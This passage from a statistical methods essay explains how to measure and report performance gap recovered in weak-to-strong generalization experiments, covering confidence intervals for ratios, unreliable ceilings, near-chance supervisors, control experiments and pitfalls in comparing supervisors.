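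An unbounded interval can still exclude some values. Suppose the student in the narrow-gap case had scored 92%, with the supervisor still at 88% and the ceiling at 90%. The 95% interval would then contain everything below −3.09 and everything above 0.84. It excludes 0 because the student is clearly better than its supervisor. It extends in both directions because the data don't determine whether the true gap is positive or negative, and a small gap of either sign makes PGR a large number of the same sign.

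No method can always return a finite interval for PGR and still guarantee a positive confidence level. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that for a broad class of problems no interval can have both a guaranteed positive confidence level and a finite average length. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, showed that for a related class of regression models, intervals that are always finite have a minimum coverage of zero at any fixed sample size, however large. Von Luxburg and Franz apply the result to ratios of averages, which include PGR.

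If the student's true gain stays at 4 points while the true gap shrinks from 0.1 points to 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the true PGR grows from 40 to 400 to 4,000. The test results hardly change, because a gap of 0.01 points is indistinguishable from one of 0.001 on a test of 1,000 questions. A method that always returns finite intervals will therefore nearly always return one that ends below some large number, and a small enough gap puts the true PGR above that number, outside the interval.

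The symmetric interval can miss the true PGR in most experiments when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 88%, a student at 92%, a gap of 0.1 points and 1,000 questions, a nominal 95% interval contains the true PGR of 40 in fewer than a third of experiments. With a gap of 0.01 points, it contains the true PGR of 400 in fewer than a tenth. When the true PGR is close to 0.5, the interval can cover it at least 95% of the time even with a small gap, because extreme measured ratios also have very large standard errors. But an experimenter who measures a small gap can't know that the true PGR is moderate.

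The impossibility proof depends on true gaps arbitrarily close to zero, so the one legitimate way to get a finite interval is to rule out such gaps with strong outside evidence. For example, a much larger test of the same two models might show that the gap is at least 5 points. The interval then depends on that evidence and should be reported with it.

### Testing a threshold without dividing

Many questions about PGR don't need an interval. To find out whether a student closed more than half the gap, set r to 0.5. The contrast becomes

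S − (W + C)/2,

which is the distance between the student and the midpoint of the supervisor and the ceiling. Suppose a student in the wide-gap case scored 80%. The midpoint is 75%, the student is 5 points above it, and the standard error of the contrast is 1.56 points. That is 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that PGR is above 0.5. The same test with r = 0 compares the student with its supervisor, and with r = 1 it compares the student with the ceiling.

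The midpoint test still works when the gap is too small for a useful interval. The student at 92%, with a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, is 3 points above the midpoint, or 2.7 standard errors. The experimenter can say that the student is more accurate than the average of the other two models, but can't conclude that PGR is above 0.5. This experiment hasn't ruled out a negative gap, and dividing by a negative gap would reverse the inequality.

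A claim that PGR is above 0.5, with the ceiling above the supervisor, therefore needs two tests, one for the contrast and one for the gap. If the claim is made only when both estimates are more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, the one-sided 5% threshold, the chance of a false claim is still at most 5%. This is because the claim is false only if the true value of at least one of the two quantities is zero or negative, and that quantity passes its test at most 5% of the time.

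### Checking the gap before calculating PGR

All of this suggests a check to make before calculating any ratio. Divide the gap by its own standard error:

z = (C − W) / SE(C − W).

The standard error should be calculated from the question-level differences c − w, with the cluster correction where it applies and an allowance for variation across seeds if training noise matters. This check doesn't require the student's results, so an experimenter can do it before training the student.

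When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is less than about 2 standard errors, it is not significantly different from zero at the 95% level, and the Fieller interval is unbounded whatever the student scored. This threshold follows from the algebra. The PGR is then uninformative, which leaves only the three accuracies and any contrasts of interest to report.

**When z is between 2 and 3**, the Fieller interval is finite but may be too wide to be useful, like the one from −3.7 to 3.4 at z = 2.02. It is still the only one of the three intervals that is safe to use in this range.

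**When z is above 3**, the bootstrap becomes reasonable. With normal errors, only about one draw in 740 has a negative gap at z = 3, too few to move the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles much. For the symmetric interval, Marsaglia's stricter limit of 4 seems better, because at z = 3.4 (third row of the table) the interval's lower end is still 0.16 too high.

An interval that can be trusted under these thresholds may still be too wide to be useful. When PGR is near 0.5 and the errors are independent, the interval extends about 1.7/z on either side of the measured value. At z = 4, that is more than 0.4 each way. Measuring PGR to within 0.2 requires a z of about 8.5, and to within 0.1 about 17, which is roughly the z in the wide-gap case.

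Using the check as a filter can also make the reported intervals unreliable. Tsao (1998) showed that if experimenters report Fieller-type intervals only when they are finite, the minimum coverage of the reported intervals is zero under some conditions. An experimenter who runs 20 supervisor–student pairs and publishes PGRs only for those that pass should therefore also publish W, S, C and z for the pairs that failed.

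## Supervisors nearly as accurate as the student's ceiling

When a supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling, the small gap tends to show up in published results as PGRs far above 1 or below 0, blank cells in a table, datasets missing from an average, or a graph whose axis cuts off some points. Readers can quickly check a strange PGR by multiplying it by the gap, which gives the student's gain over the supervisor in percentage points. A PGR of −2.4 means a loss of 2.4 points if the gap is 1 point, and a loss of 48 points if the gap is 20.

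### A supervisor above the ceiling

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tried to protect students from wrong labels. They asked the supervisor several versions of each question and trained the student only on the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. In their closest pairing, Mistral-7B supervised the slightly larger Llama3-8B. They left PGR blank on two of four datasets because the supervisor had scored above the student's ceiling. The values in brackets are what the formula gives from the rounded accuracies.

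| Dataset | W (%) | C (%) | Ordinary student (%) | PGR | Filtered student (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.9 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 0.31 | 60.3 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 | −2.43 | 10.5 | −1.07 |
| HellaSwag | 89.4 | 89.1 | 86.6 | blank (9.3) | 90.0 | blank (−2.0) |
| ETHICS | 89.4 | 86.5 | 66.9 | blank (7.8) | 85.9 | blank (1.2) |

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the formula would have ranked the two students backwards. The student that scored 2.8 points below its supervisor would have had a PGR of about 9, and the student that beat its supervisor would have had a PGR of −2. Leaving PGR blank is better than reporting either number. But on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, the blank leaves the worst result in the paper's main table out of the PGR columns. Ordinary training left the student 22.5 points below its supervisor, the largest shortfall among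 the 16 combinations of models and datasets.

Guo and Yang's rule depends on the sign of the gap, not its size. The HellaSwag gap of −0.3 points amounts to 15 of 5,000 test questions, or about half a standard error if the models' errors are independent, so the ceiling may be above the supervisor. The gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is positive but no better established, at about 13 of 1,319 questions, or 0.8 standard errors. The paper still reports PGRs for it to three decimal places. Another student, trained to give more weight to the supervisor's more frequent answers, scored 12.4% on GSM8K for a PGR of 0.85, so a difference of 3.2 points in accuracy separates a student that seems to have failed badly from one that seems to have recovered most of the gap.

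The paper's results also happen to show how much W can vary. Guo and Yang used Mistral-7B as a student in another pairing, so they trained it on correct labels twice, on different questions each time. The copy used as the supervisor scored 11.6% on GSM8K, and the copy used as the ceiling in the other pairing scored 12.6%. That difference is as large as the gap between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. If the second copy had been the supervisor, W and C would have been equal to the nearest tenth of a point, and PGR would have been meaningless or undefined. On HellaSwag the two copies differed by 0.8 points, more than twice the gap between the two models.

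### Saturated datasets and a cropped graph

EleutherAI left out four datasets, three from ETHICS plus OpenBookQA, on which all three models had a ROC AUC above 0.999. AUC can't exceed 1, so the performance gap was less than 0.001 on each. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all of the other 21 datasets.

This exclusion is easy to defend, because a test on which the supervisor is already almost perfect can't show whether a student improved on the supervisor. But it limits the finding to datasets where students had room to beat their supervisors, which they did consistently.

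In another experiment, EleutherAI used the weak labels to train probes, which are simple classifiers that take a large model's internal activations as input. EleutherAI notes that one graph of the results cuts off some points with extremely low PGRs. Leaving out only low points makes the probes look better than they were. This does little harm here, because EleutherAI concluded that the probes performed poorly anyway, but it would matter much more in a paper that recommended them. EleutherAI also plotted the difference in AUC between the probes and the weak labels, which, unlike PGR, can't become extreme because of a small denominator.

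### Recovering more than the whole gap

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports PGRs as high as 134%. In its method, the supervisor answers every question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where the answers mostly agree. This student then answers the discarded questions. A fresh copy of the large model trains on the first student's training set plus the new answers that were consistent enough.

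On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 67 billion. The main test has 500 problems, so each accuracy percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 11.4 | 57 | 0% |
| Student, ordinary training | 16.8 | 84 | 65.85% |
| Ceiling | 19.6 | 98 | 100% |
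| Best student after two rounds | 21.8 | 109 | 126.83% |
| Best student after three rounds | 22.4 | 112 | 134.15% |

The gap is 41 problems, so each extra correct answer from a student adds 2.4 points of PGR. The 65.85% for ordinary training is 27/41. If the errors are independent, its standard error is about 26 points, and the 95% interval from Fieller's method is 16% to 138%. The gap is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so it passes the significance check, but the interval is too wide to show whether the student recovered a small part of the gap or all of it.

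The PGR of 126.83% comes from a lead of 11 problems over the ceiling. That is 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the student was really better. This PGR was also the highest among 20 combinations of filtering thresholds in the first two rounds. Seven of the 20 had a PGR above 100%, but they aren't independent evidence because they all used the same measured ceiling.

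Shi and colleagues recognised that 500 problems might be too few when the gap is small, so they rescored 13 of the students on the full 5,000-problem test. The best two-round student fell from 126.83% to 107.24%, and a student that had exactly matched the ceiling fell from 100% to 76.44%. The number of students above 100% dropped from seven to three. The highest of the three was 1.2 points above the ceiling, or about 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent.

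They attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor, which scored only 9.34% on the larger test, and conclude that the 500 problems are a reliable substitute. But the supervisor's lower score explains little of the change. Changing only that score, from 11.4% to 9.34%, would lower the best student's PGR from 127% to 121%. The rest of the fall, to 107%, happened because the ceiling did better on the larger test and the student did worse. For the student that had matched the ceiling, the supervisor's score explains none of the change, since PGR is 100% whenever S equals C, whatever W is. The smaller test gave a fair idea of the students' general level, as all 13 stayed above 69%, but it was a poor guide to whether any had beaten the ceiling.

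### How far the ceiling can be trusted

A true PGR above 1 would be impossible if C were a real upper limit. Burns and colleagues intended the ceiling to represent the strong model's full capability on a task, but like everyone else, they measured the accuracy of a model trained in one particular way on a limited number of labels.

An error in the ceiling changes PGR most when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling. Suppose better training would have raised the ceiling from 90% to 92%. With a supervisor at 60% and a student at 75%, PGR would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47. With a supervisor at 86% and a student at 88%, it would fall from 0.50 to 0.33.

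The choice of training method can move the ceiling by much more than 2 points. Burns and colleagues compared two ways of training on correct labels, averaged over some of their language tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 82%, and training only a linear probe on its final activations gave 72%. With a supervisor at 62%, a student at 72% would have a PGR of 1 if the probe set the ceiling and 0.5 if the fine-tuned model did. Poor training settings can also move the ceiling. Guo and Yang used the same settings for every model. Mistral-7B reached 89.4% and 89.8% on ETHICS in its two runs, while the larger Llama3-8B reached only 86.5%. Llama3-8B may be worse at this task, but the settings may also have suited it less well.

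A ceiling also depends on how much training data it gets. The filtered student that beat the ceiling on HellaSwag had trained on several versions of each question, so it had seen more examples than the ceiling. When Guo and Yang cut the student's training set to the ordinary size, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.4%, below the ceiling's 89.1%. The accuracy of students trained with re-weighted answers fell similarly, from 89.9% to 87.1%. These students' lead over the ceiling seems to have come from the extra training examples, not from anything special about weak labels.

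Wrong answers in the training data can lower C directly but reach the student only through its supervisor, so PGR may come out too high. In a test with two answer choices, random errors in the answer key pull every measured accuracy towards 50% by the same proportion. If 5% of the test answers are wrong, both the gain and the gap shrink by a tenth, so PGR stays the same, although the smaller gap makes it noisier.

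Finally, the supervisor may know things that the strong model can't learn from the available correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that students correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. The paper attributes these answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some are probably luck, because a second training run of the ceiling would also get some of those questions right. Still, the paper's alternative ceiling, which credits the supervisor's separate knowledge, is 2.9 points higher than the usual one. On the paper's average accuracies, using it would reduce PGR from 0.46 to 0.33.

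A fair comparison trains the ceiling model in the same way as the student, except for the labels. Burns and colleagues did this in their reward-model experiment, where they gave the students an extra training step on the conversations and answers in the preference data, without the human preference labels. PGR still rose by about 10–20% when measured against a ceiling retrained with the same step.

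The improvement would have looked larger with the old ceiling. In an invented example, the extra step raises the student from 61% to 63% and the ceiling from 70% to 72%, while the supervisor stays at 60%. PGR rises from 0.10 to 0.25 with the new ceiling, but to 0.30 with the old one. Burns and colleagues also tried giving the supervisors the extra step, and PGR still improved, so their conclusion doesn't depend on giving the step only to the larger models.

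A PGR slightly above 1 is a reason to check whether the ceiling model had the same amount of data, the same extra training and as much tuning as the student. It is no reason to suspect an arithmetic mistake, because a student can outperform the ceiling model. With one training method, for example, the reward-model students of Le and colleagues scored on average 0.11 points above models trained on correct labels.

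### Excluding, clipping and leaving blank

A sound dataset can produce an extreme PGR. *NatureBench* (2026), which measures coding agents against published scientific results, also divides by a quantity that is sometimes tiny. An audit of every task with an extreme score found no errors in the tasks. Removing such cases as "outliers" would discard sound accuracy measurements because of a problem with the ratio.

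Dropping a whole dataset can also make weak supervision look safer than it is. When the supervisor is almost as accurate as the student's ceiling, the student can gain little accuracy but can lose a lot, as happened on ETHICS. An average over the remaining datasets covers only cases with more room for improvement.

Selecting datasets by their measured gap introduces a further bias, because a gap is more likely to pass a minimum size if noise has made C too high or W too low. Suppose the true accuracies are 84% for the supervisor and 88% for the ceiling, but they are measured as 83% and 89%. A student at 84% then has a measured PGR of 0.17 instead of 0, and a student at 87.6% has a measured PGR of 0.77 instead of 0.9. If the noise in W and C is similar and independent, this selection pulls measured PGRs towards 0.5. Leaving cells blank biases any average of the remaining cells in the same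 way, but it shows readers which cases are missing.

Clipping keeps every dataset but limits the ratio to a fixed range. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune machine-learning experiments, uses a score of the same form as PGR, with a baseline in place of the supervisor and a published result in place of the ceiling. It limits each task's score to between −1 and 1 so that tasks with small gaps don't dominate the average. With 30 tasks, no single task can move the average by more than 0.07.

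Clipping can give very different results the same score. Three of the agents averaged exactly −1.000 on the benchmark's two graph tasks, so each of them hit the lower limit on both. Readers can't tell from the clipped scores whether an agent made the experiments slightly worse on a task with a small gap or ruined them completely. Clipping also turns noise into bias near the limits, because it cuts off errors that go past a limit but keeps errors in the other direction. If the true PGR is 1 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.36, about the standard error of the 126.83% result, values clipped at 1 would average 0.86.

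Reporting only accuracies avoids all these distortions, but researchers then lose the common scale that lets them pool results across tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* mostly reports accuracies and puts PGR in an appendix.

Experimenters should choose an option before they see the student's accuracy. Otherwise they can call a gap "too small" when the student did badly and accept a similar gap when it did well, perhaps without noticing. *AgentHPOBench* requires the denominator to be positive and uses the same baseline for every agent, so an agent's result can't affect whether a task counts. A rule for PGR can likewise use only W and C, by requiring the gap between them to be at least a set number of standard errors.

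Fixing the rule in advance stops experimenters from choosing one that favours their results, but it doesn't remove the bias towards 0.5, because datasets can still pass when chance inflates their measured gap. To reduce this bias, experimenters can use half the test questions to decide which datasets qualify and the other half to calculate PGR. This makes each PGR about 1.4 times as noisy, and it doesn't correct for a lucky training run, which affects both halves. Papers should still include the accuracies for datasets that fail the rule, or a loss like the ETHICS student's would go unreported.

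## Supervisors barely better than chance

For a given student, PGR is least noisy when the supervisor is near chance, because this leaves the widest possible gap. With a supervisor at 52%, a ceiling at 90% and a student halfway between them, the gap is 38 points, and PGR has a standard error of 0.045 on 1,000 test questions. In the earlier examples with a supervisor at 88%, the standard error was 0.61.

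The exception is an experiment in which the ceiling is near chance too. If W is 51% and C is 54%, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero on 1,000 questions, so PGR is uninformative. The ceiling may be low because the task is too hard for the strong model or because the model was trained on too few correct labels. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, describe theoretical cases where a student trained on many weak labels does well, but would do no better than guessing if trained on the few correct labels its supervisor had. The ceiling model therefore needs as many correct labels as the student has weak ones.

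When the ceiling is well above chance, PGR is precise but hard to interpret.

### What the student already knew

Suppose the strong model's zero-shot baseline, Z, is 75%. If it learns nothing at all from the weak labels and stays at 75%, its PGR is

(Z − W) / (C − W) = (75 − 52) / (90 − 52) = 0.61.

This looks like a good result, although the supervisor contributed nothing. (With a supervisor at 70%, the same student would have a PGR of only 0.25.)

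If training does change the student's accuracy, PGR has two parts:

PGR = (Z − W) / (C − W) + (S − Z) / (C − W).

A student that improves from 75% to 80% has a PGR of 0.74, but a prompt alone would have given 0.61. The remainder, which comes from training, can also be negative. Burns and colleagues found this in their chess experiments, where some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. The models had seen many games by good players during pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles, and training on bad moves made them worse. PGR can hide such a loss. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the untrained strong model 40%, the student 30% and the ceiling 60%. PGR is 0.4, even though training reduced the model's correct answers by a quarter. In the real experiments, PGR was close to zero with the smallest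 supervisors, so nobody would have mistaken those students for successes.

Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many tasks. When the examples had weak labels instead, the largest students did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better. Much of the recovery in these models may therefore need very little supervision.

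Burns and colleagues want to know whether flawed labels can bring out abilities a strong model already has. A high PGR from terrible labels would be an excellent result if the labels brought those abilities out, but PGR doesn't show whether they did. Suppose training on weak labels gets 75%. PGR is the same whether a one-sentence prompt gets 75%, which would make the supervisor unnecessary, or 55%, which would mean the labels were useful.

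A model may also contain information that no prompt brings out. To test this, Burns and colleagues used image models that had never been trained on category labels and could not be prompted for them. An older network, AlexNet, labelled the images, and simple classifiers were trained on those labels using the newer models' internal representations. The classifiers recovered 57.8% and 41.5% of the gap. This supports the reply, but not for near-chance supervisors, because AlexNet was 56.6% accurate on a task where guessing would score about 0.1%.

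How much the student already knows can affect the result even when the labels stay the same. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 154 copies of one model and 317 of another, saved at successive points in pretraining. Smaller models supplied the labels, which were predictions of which of two answers people prefer. The earliest copies did not beat their supervisor, but later ones did. In one setting, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on a copy's internal representations explained about 90% of the variation in how well that copy learned from weak labels.

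### A few points of label accuracy can decide the outcome

A student with enough data can learn a task from labels only slightly better than guesses if the label errors are random. For example, a task might have two possible answers and many kinds of question, with all questions of one kind sharing the same answer. For each kind, the student learns whichever label it sees more often. It would score 100% with correct labels, so C is 100%. The table shows its accuracy with 101 and 1,001 weak labels per kind of question.

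| Label accuracy, W (%) | S (%), 101 labels | PGR | S (%), 1,001 labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34 | −0.26 | 10 | −0.73 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 51 | 58 | 0.14 | 74 | 0.46 |
| 52 | 66 | 0.28 | 90 | 0.79 |
| 55 | 84 | 0.65 | 99.9 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 98 | 0.95 | 100 | 1.00 |

With 1,001 labels, raising label accuracy from 50% to 52% raises PGR from 0 to 0.79. If accuracy is below 50%, the student learns the wrong answers, and more data makes the student worse. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between their accuracy and 50%, so the student needs about 100 times as many labels at 51% accuracy as at 60%.

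Experimenters therefore need to know W precisely, and an ordinary test set is often too small for that. On 1,000 questions, a score of 52% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is compatible with guessing. Two supervisors trained from different seeds might both score 52% on the test, while one produces a nearly perfect student and the other a useless one. Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by checking the labels the student trained on, since they have the correct answers to those questions too. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.5 points.

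Wu and Sahai prove that the outcome can be just as abrupt when the errors aren't random. In their linear model, the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. As the amount of data grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, and the student's approaches either 100% or 50%, depending on how many weak labels it has. The student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π,

where λ is the ratio of signal to noise in what it has learned. Going from 52% to 90% requires λ to grow about fiftyfold, from 0.06 to 3.1. They don't expect such a sharp jump in practice, because real datasets are finite and the correct answer rarely depends on a single feature of the model. In their own small simulations, accuracy rose gradually as they added weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) has a similar simulated result. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted every label but stayed close to its supervisor's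 accuracy, and with 2,000 it did better than the supervisor.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a grader rewards its answers, has a similar threshold. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with a deliberately unreliable grader. They describe the grader by J, the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. On a balanced two-way task, J is 2W − 1, so chance is J = 0. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. Their theory predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect grader. But training was already much slower at J = 0.3, which corresponds to 65% accuracy, so a near-chance grader could easily look useless in an experiment with a fixed training budget.

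Real supervisors also make systematic errors, and more data doesn't remove errors that the student can imitate. Burns and colleagues isolated this effect on SciQ with simple classifiers. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. With randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student finished close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had averaged out the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

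Adding noise can therefore raise PGR without improving the student. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate, its student copies it and also scores 80%, and the ceiling is 90%, so PGR is 0. Flipping a random 47% of the supervisor's labels lowers their accuracy to 52%. With enough data, a student trained on the noisy labels still reaches 80%, but its PGR measured against those labels is 0.74.

Li and Cai analyse students that are linear-regression models. In their analysis, the student's improvement over the supervisor in squared error equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, minus the error the student would still have if it were trained on correct labels.

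### Information from the training method

A training method can also contain information that came from neither model. Burns and colleagues tested a confidence method in which the student trains partly on the weak labels and partly on its own predictions, rounded to "yes" or "no". For the largest students, these predictions made up as much as three quarters of the training target. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

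The rounding uses an outside fact, that the researchers had balanced the datasets, to set the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Suppose a student scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, but all its scores are above 0.5. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it answers "yes" every time and is 50% accurate. Moving the cutoff to the median score makes it 100% accurate without any information about individual questions.

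The balance assumption probably explains only a small part of the jump to 80%. Burns and colleagues report that it made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few settings. When they made copying trivial by putting the supervisor's answer in every prompt, the confidence method's average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, so knowing the class balance wasn't enough on its own. Most of the improvement seems to come from strengthening the student's own predictions, so the zero-shot baseline is especially important for this method. A fair comparison also uses the same balanced cutoff for the ordinary student and the zero-shot model.

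Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, between 5% and 20% of each class. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. These were preliminary experiments without careful tuning, but the result makes sense if errors are roughly random. In that case, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(2W − 1)², where W is the labels' accuracy, so the value of each label grows with (2W − 1)². Keeping a fifth of the labels helps only if each one becomes at least five times as valuable. Starting from 60% accuracy, the remaining labels need to be about 72% accurate, which is plausible. Starting from 75%, even perfect labels would be only four times as valuable. A method that works well with a near-chance supervisor may therefore not help when the supervisor is more accurate.

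### Controls

Recent experiments show that a model can sometimes improve when trained on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced 74% as much improvement. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

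The cause is still disputed. Qwen may have memorised some of the test, because it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems after seeing the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. With random rewards, a copy of OLMo 2 from the end of the main pretraining stage gained 4.3 points on average, and a copy from slightly later in training gained 26.8.

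Random rewards differ from random labels because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so fine-tuning on weak labels needs its own controls.

**Zero-shot and few-shot baselines.** The zero-shot baseline should use a prompt that suits the model, because a bad prompt makes later training look better than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Experimenters can use a separate validation set to choose among several prompts. A few-shot baseline with weakly labelled examples shows whether the student needed fine-tuning.

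In the shuffled-label control, the experimenter reassigns the weak labels to questions at random and trains a new student on them. This keeps the questions, the format and the proportion of each answer, but removes the link between question and label. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* uses this as its default control when a student learns from another model's choices. The prompts should stay the same because they can greatly affect accuracy. When Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random text but kept the instructions, random rewards still raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instructions, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

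In a clean experiment, a student trained on shuffled labels scores at chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), simple classifiers on a three-way task averaged 33.2% with shuffled labels and between 69% and 91% with real ones. A fine-tuned language model may stay above chance. Burns and colleagues, for example, initialized the student's output layer from the weights for the words "0" and "1", so the student may begin with some ability to answer. In that case, the accuracy of a student trained on shuffled labels is a better reference point than 50%.

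Small training sets need several shuffles of the labels. With 1,000 labels, the accuracy of a shuffle has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points around 50%, so a single shuffle can by chance be as accurate as a 52% supervisor.

*Behavioral Shadows* also includes a control in which the student trains on its own top choices instead of the teacher's. The weak-to-strong equivalent is to train the strong model on its own zero-shot answers. If this student does as well as the one trained on weak labels, the improvement didn't depend on the supervisor.

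Experiments with near-chance supervisors should use several seeds. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have changed little on average. If half of all runs succeed, three seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, which would give a false impression of consistency. Yao and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of five seeds, but individual results are more informative when runs fall into two such groups. Some repetitions should also retrain the supervisor, because a supervisor with 52% accuracy on one seed may have 50% on the next.

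## Comparing supervisors of different strength

Experimenters often train one student on labels from several supervisors and plot PGR against the supervisors' accuracy. The curve can slope steeply even if the student's accuracy never changes and every measurement is exact. Suppose the student always scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%:

| W (%) | S (%) | C (%) | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
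| 50 | 80 | 90 | +30 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 80 | 90 | +10 | 0.50 |
| 79 | 80 | 90 | +1 | 0.09 |
| 81 | 80 | 90 | −1 | −0.11 |

The student's PGR falls as its supervisors get better. This is what one would expect from a student that ignored the labels and relied on what it already knew, so the lower PGR alone doesn't show that the student is doing worse.

The reason is clearer from the share of the gap that remains open, 1 − PGR = (C − S) / (C − W). The student is always 10 points below the ceiling. Those 10 points are a quarter of the gap when the supervisor is at 50%, and more than the whole gap when it is at 81%. For PGR to stay constant, the student has to improve by 1 − PGR points for every point its supervisor improves, which is 0.9 points at a PGR of 0.1 and 0.25 points at a PGR of 0.75.

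Physics teachers have run into a similar problem. They often test a class before and after a course and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, which is PGR with a ceiling of 100%. Hake, who introduced this "normalized gain" in 1998, argued that it did not depend on how much a class knew at the start. Later studies found that it did, though they disagreed about the direction. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues analysed 4,551 students' scores and found that the measure favoured groups with high starting scores (*A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, 2016). They also cite a study in which men appeared to learn more than women on normalized gain but not on any other measure, including exams and course grades.

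The problem is smaller when the zero point is fixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses the strong model's zero-shot baseline as the zero point, instead of a supervisor's performance. Recovery on college science questions was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones. Since both ends of the scale were the same in the two cases, the model trained on third-grade questions must have been less accurate.

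### Two students with one supervisor

PGR can also rank students in the opposite order to their accuracy, as it did for the two students that Burns and colleagues trained on AlexNet's labels for ImageNet, a standard image dataset.

| Student | W (%) | S (%) | C (%) | Gain (points) | Gap (points) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5 |

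The ViT-B/8 student is 3.5 points more accurate than the other student and gained nearly twice as much over the supervisor, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. It would have needed 67.2% accuracy to match the other student's PGR. If the models' errors on the 10,000 test images are independent, the difference in accuracy is about 5 standard errors and the difference in PGR only about 1.9, so the accuracy ranking is much better established.

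ViT-B/8 is the better choice for anyone who needs a classifier, but PGR is more relevant to how much of a model's ability weak labels can bring out. ViT-B/8 finished 10.7 points below its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for ResNet-50. If ceilings keep rising faster than students' accuracy, weak supervision will leave more ability unused, even though each new student is better than the last.

When one student has several possible supervisors, the aim is usually to choose the best one. C is the same for all of them, so comparing S is enough to decide. Suppose a supervisor at 60% produces a student at 78%, and a supervisor at 80% produces a student at 84%. With a ceiling of 90%, the second student is better at the task, even though the first has the larger gain (18 points against 4) and the higher PGR (0.6 against 0.4).

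Li and Cai prove that choosing supervisors by the largest gain can produce a student arbitrarily worse than the best available one. In their analysis, the sign of the gain determines whether to train a student or use the supervisor's predictions directly. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can also be unreliable. In an artificial set of supervisors with structured errors, they found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors were unstructured.

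The same conflict appears in real results when researchers measure improvement from a different starting point. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* compares students trained on all of a supervisor's answers with students trained on a selection of them. Selection helped most with the weakest supervisor, Gemma-2b, adding 13.87 points, and least with Mistral-7b, adding 4.63. But the student supervised by Mistral-7b reached 65.96%, while the one supervised by Gemma-2b reached 42.91%.

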